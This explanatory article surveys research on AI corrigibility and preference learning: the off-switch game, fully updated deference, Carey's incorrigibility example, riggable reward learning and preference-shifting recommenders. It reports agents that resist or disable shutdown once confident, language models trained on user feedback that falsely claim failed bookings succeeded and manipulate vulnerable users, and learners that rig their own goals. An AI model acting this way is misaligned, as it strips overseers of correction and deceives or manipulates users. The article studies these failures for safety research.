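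Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 points with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. A person who knows the action's value will allow it only when it is good, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The table repeats the calculation for more confident robots. Its last column shows how often the person can make the wrong decision before the robot does better by acting alone.

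| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Let the person decide | Gain from waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse if the person always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot is also uncertain whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The person's decision is the feedback, and it helps the robot only while the robot is uncertain.

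The last column shows why certainty is dangerous. In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 99% sure will therefore overrule a person who is wrong 2% of the time, even if its 99% is badly miscalibrated.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

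gain from waiting = σ² × average slope of the person's response − |μ| × chance of being overruled

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. If the person's decisions have nothing to do with the value, the slope is zero and waiting can only do harm. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. When people are imperfectly rational, its robot keeps the off switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

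In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at picking out actions worth proposing, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The argument for keeping uncertainty therefore supports keeping it accurate, which is also the aim of calibration training.

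### What if the agent has learned all it can?

The result assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the robot in the first row can find out whether the action is good, but doing so subtracts 0.5 points. Disabling the switch and investigating is then worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, which is less than the 6 from waiting for a perfect judge but more than the 5 from waiting for someone who is wrong 10% of the time.

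The argument from fully updated deference extends this to an agent's whole set of goals. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an agent that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips of some colour but doesn't know which colour. If people reach for the off switch, that is at most evidence about the colour. The agent's best plan is to resist being switched off, learn which colour people like, and then make the paperclips. Because it foresees that it will finish learning, it has a reason to resist from the start.

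The article relays an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute developed the objection. Russell answers that the example works only because the agent started by assigning zero probability to what people actually want. He argues that an agent with a broader range of hypotheses would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. If the goal it ended up learning were only slightly wrong, he adds, people would probably still be far better off than without its help.

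Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It would then act on the average of its remaining hypotheses. He expects that, under any learning rule people can currently write down, this average would be disastrously far from what people value. According to the article, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

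The two sides disagree less about the off switch. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer while it is still learning from people, and the forum discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also accepts that this uncertainty matters only while there is information left to gain. Losing that reason to defer may not matter if the agent's final view is right. But developers want an off switch mainly in case they got the learning rule wrong, and in that case uncertainty can fail to make the agent defer.

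*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a formal reason why an agent can remain uncertain about what someone wants after observing their behaviour. Suppose one possible user wants only tea, while another is equally happy with tea, coffee or juice and picks at random. The agent initially considers each user equally likely, then sees the user choose tea. Even if users always choose something they want, this raises the probability of the first user to only 75%. If two goals lead to exactly the same behaviour, watching for longer doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

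Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a different objection, which applies even if the agent hasn't finished learning. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function has a sign error. Half of these errors make a terrible outcome look attractive, and the agent ignores an order to shut down. This happens in 5% of cases and loses 50 points each time, which averages to 2.5 points over all cases. The other cases gain at most 2 points each, so using the agent loses at least 0.6 points on average. The agent's uncertainty about the person's goal doesn't help, because the faulty reward function favours the risky action under both goals the agent considers possible.

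If the developers instead hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, they can average 0.9 points. But this fails if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the order would reach it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, carefully checked component rather than on all of the agent's beliefs being correct.

All these results concern agents that maximise expected value over an explicit set of possible goals. A language model has no such set that developers can inspect or edit. In the exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to give a system trained by gradient descent this kind of uncertainty about its goals. Russell replied that this applies only to deep learning systems, but today's language models are among them. None of these studies tested whether a language model with better-calibrated uncertainty is more willing to accept correction.

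### Becoming surer of people by changing them

A system can also reduce its uncertainty about what people want by making them easier to predict. Russell has argued that a recommender rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by changing its users' preferences, and that people with more extreme political views may be more predictable. Suppose a user clicks on sport half the time and politics the other half, so the uncertainty about the topic of each click is 1 bit. If months of recommendations raise the share of politics to 95%, the uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits.

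This problem differs from the false confidence of a model rewarded for certainty, because the recommender's new predictions are correct. The recommender would pass a calibration test and score well under a proper scoring rule. Both checks compare predictions with outcomes, so they don't reveal that the recommender has changed the outcomes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a very simple test for this behaviour. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both minimises its expected error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next prediction easier.

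Learners under ordinary gradient training almost never learned to cheat, because the training adjusted each prediction using only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had made their later predictions easier now scored better and were copied, so large populations often learned to cheat. The loss function was the same in both cases, so developers can't rule out this kind of influence by looking at the objective alone.

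Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had made, largely fixed the problem in the simple test but not in the recommender. The researchers built the simulated users to be changeable, so the experiment shows what a learner may do with such users but doesn't measure how changeable real people are.

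### When can a learner steer what it learns?

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when an agent can influence the goal it is learning. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point if medicine is the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by choosing which parent to ask. Either answer removes all the child's uncertainty, so an objective based on entropy would give the two questions the same score.

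The condition for a process that the agent can't steer is

P(goal | what happened) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | what happened)

The right goal must be a fact about the world, and the agent's actions may affect only how much it learns about that fact. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process that meets this condition uninfluenceable. If the parents always agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

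They also define a weaker condition. A process is unriggable if the goal the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever the agent does. This resembles the rule that a Bayesian learner's belief after an answer should, on average, equal its belief before. But the weaker condition isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that its goal is for black to win if it plays white, and for white to win if it plays black. White winning is still the goal half the time, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent can now achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

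In a small simulated world, the researchers compared an ordinary agent, which adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, with an agent whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its reward by its own measure | Its true reward | True reward of the fixed-goal agent |
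|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it already knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and becomes a banker | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

An agent can gain by keeping uncertainty as well as by removing it, so uncertainty is not safe in itself. In the second row, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but it avoided asking them because staying officially undecided let it count half the banker's reward.

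Armstrong and colleagues' general remedy is to define the agent's goal as what people would have said it was if the agent had taken some default course, such as never being switched on. The agent can't influence that answer, but developers have to define it fully in advance. They concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This suggests that, in RLHF, comparisons collected before training are less open to rigging than feedback from users who keep talking to the model, because the new policy can't influence choices raters have already made.

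### Evidence from language models and their users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave it bad ratings when it told them about the error. In another test, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users then chose the harmful action much more often.

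When only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-style conversations were open to manipulation and rewarded harmful encouragement, the model still learned to recognise them from their background and gave such encouragement only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect the change. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Filtering the training data with another model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

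This is good evidence that training on people's reactions can teach a language model to influence those reactions. It is weaker evidence for Russell's argument, because the reward was approval rather than predictability. The researchers also designed the harmful choices to lead to better ratings later, and they describe that part of the setup as unrealistic.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for real conversations on Claude.ai that might leave people with less control over their own beliefs or decisions. These were a small share of the total, but users gave the more serious ones a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes ranked the disempowering reply higher. Training on these signals could reward unwanted influence, though the study doesn't show that it has. The paper notes that some people may want to hand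 over decisions.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large field experiment that found less influence than Russell's argument might suggest. Researchers switched off the personalised feed for some users of a social media platform. These users viewed about 35 fewer posts a month than other users, who viewed roughly 250, but a later survey found no difference in political attitudes. This is evidence against a strong, quickly reversible effect of personalisation on political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about lasting effects, because removing a recommender may not undo changes it has already caused.

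Developers could also limit a system's influence on its users directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) recommends estimating how a recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it, and penalising unwanted changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over time. It measures these shifts against how the person's preferences would have developed under a reference system.

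Choosing that reference system is difficult because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If a model shows someone strong evidence that smoking is harmful, the person's preferences may change a lot, and a strict limit would count that change as heavily as one caused by manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each definition either risked permitting undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.
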